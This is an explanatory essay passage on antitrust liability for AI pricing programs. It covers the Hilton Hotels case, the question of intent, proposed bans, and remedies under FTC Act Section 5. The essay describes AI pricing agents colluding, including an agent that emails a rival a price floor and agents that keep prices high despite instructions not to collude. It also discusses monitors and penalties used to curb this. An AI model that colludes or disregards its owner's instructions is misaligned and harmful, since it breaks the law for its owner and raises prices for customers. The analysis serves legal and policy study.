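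A company can be convicted under the Sherman Act for an employee's actions even if it had forbidden them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association for attracting conventions. Company policy forbade this, and the agent's manager had told him not to do it. The Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction because the agent had been acting within the scope of his job. By analogy, a pricing program's owner might still be liable if the program colluded while doing its assigned work, even if the owner had told it not to collude.

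The analogy is stronger in a civil case than in a criminal one. Hilton's agent knew what he was doing, and the law could attribute his knowledge to the company. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, and no court has decided whether a program can supply the intent that the Supreme Court required in *Gypsum*. In Glad's view, intent lies in a person's choice to feed a system and act on its output, and depends on what that person knew and did with the knowledge. An executive who tells an agent to "sort out prices with B" has plainly used it to fix prices, but one who only told it to maximise profit, and had no reason to expect the email, has not knowingly joined an agreement.

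If A's owner later reads the emails and leaves the program running, she knows of an agreement and is profiting from it. A jury could reasonably conclude that she joined it at that point, much as a new sales manager joins a bid-rigging scheme by submitting the next cover bid. Refusing to read the emails may not help, because courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it.

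But suppose there are no emails. A's owner learns from a consultant that her program has kept gravel at $12 by punishing every price cut B makes, and she is pleased. Her knowledge does not create an agreement, because she has learned only about her own firm's policy and B's response to it. Even if B's owner gets the same report and is just as pleased, the two are like managers who each know that the other doesn't want a price war. As courts now read Section 1, they may leave the programs running.

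Glad warned companies that answering "The model did it" will lead to more questions. But when pricing programs keep prices high without any apparent communication, Section 1 of the Sherman Act may not apply unless a prosecutor can find some contact between the owners, their vendors or the programs themselves.

### Rules for prices that nobody agreed on

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law ban certain kinds of pricing program, whether or not their owners had agreed to fix prices. The natural target would be a program that rewards a competitor for high prices and punishes it for low ones. The proposal partly answers Turner's old objection that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals, because an engineer can stop a program from seeing a rival's past prices, while a manager can't forget that the rival will match a price cut.

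The experiments offer some support for limiting what programs see. Q-learning programs without memory priced almost competitively, as did language models that worked from summaries. But firms also compete by matching each other's lower prices. If A's program cannot see that B has dropped to $11, A's customers may keep paying $12. It also might not be possible to identify a banned program from a line in its code. Calvano's programs had no explicit "punish" rule, only a table of numbers, and a language model has no such table to inspect.

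A limit on how often prices may change would be easier to enforce, but the gravel example suggests that it would have to be severe. At a monthly discount factor of 0.6, a firm gains from undercutting only if its rival takes at least 24 days to respond, or seven months at a factor of 0.94. Since 2001 petrol stations in Western Australia have had to hold each day's price for 24 hours, but Byrne and de Roos found in a 2019 study that stations in Perth still learned to coordinate their prices.

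If authorities tested pricing programs, before or after firms use them, they would not have to define a banned design. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspected program and run it in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with a human manager. A test could show whether the program retaliates against price cuts. But a program tested against the wrong rivals might pass easily. Trained programs lost most of their coordination when paired with a new partner, and the outcome in Lee's markets depended on which models were competing. A gravel firm could not test its program against B's without obtaining B's, and competitors who exchanged pricing programs for this purpose would create a new antitrust problem. Bichler and colleagues add that auditors would have to examine how a firm deploys its model, since the same model can price competitively in one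 setup and not in another. A vendor's certificate might therefore be of little use once a client changes the instructions.

Telling a model not to collude is the easiest remedy, and the results are mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to these instructions, and Garra found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. A written ban produced no reliable improvement in the market-division experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

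Penalties worked better. When Bracale Syrnikov's team added a separate program that watched for signs of coordination and imposed published sanctions, severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. Garra subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits, and prices fell close to the competitive level even with the profit wording. Garra could calculate the competitive price from the formula that generated demand, but a court has no such formula. Kaplow's proposal for human sellers has the same problem.

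Section 5 of the FTC Act, the 1914 ban on "unfair methods of competition", may already provide a more flexible law. It does not require an agreement. The FTC has used it against companies that invited a competitor to collude but were not accepted, including the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010. It could probably use it against a company whose agent emailed a proposed price floor to a rival that never replied. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions about their pricing programs without first accusing anyone. Because Section 5 leads to orders instead of prison or treble damages, a mistaken decision does less harm.

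Pricing programs that don't communicate with each other would be harder to challenge, even under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In 1984 the Second Circuit overturned a Federal Trade Commission order against makers of a lead additive for petrol, who had separately adopted practices such as announcing price increases early. The court said that without an agreement, the Commission needed at least some evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent business reason for their conduct. Without such a requirement, the court reasoned, companies could not tell what was legal.

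Most firms that buy a pricing program have an obvious business reason, since it saves work and responds to demand. The Commission would have a better case against the owner who read the consultant's report. If she had rejected an equally good program because it did not punish B's price cuts, she would have trouble naming a reason unrelated to weakening competition. Her knowledge does not create an agreement under Section 1, but it could be the evidence of purpose that Section 5 requires. No court has yet decided such a case.
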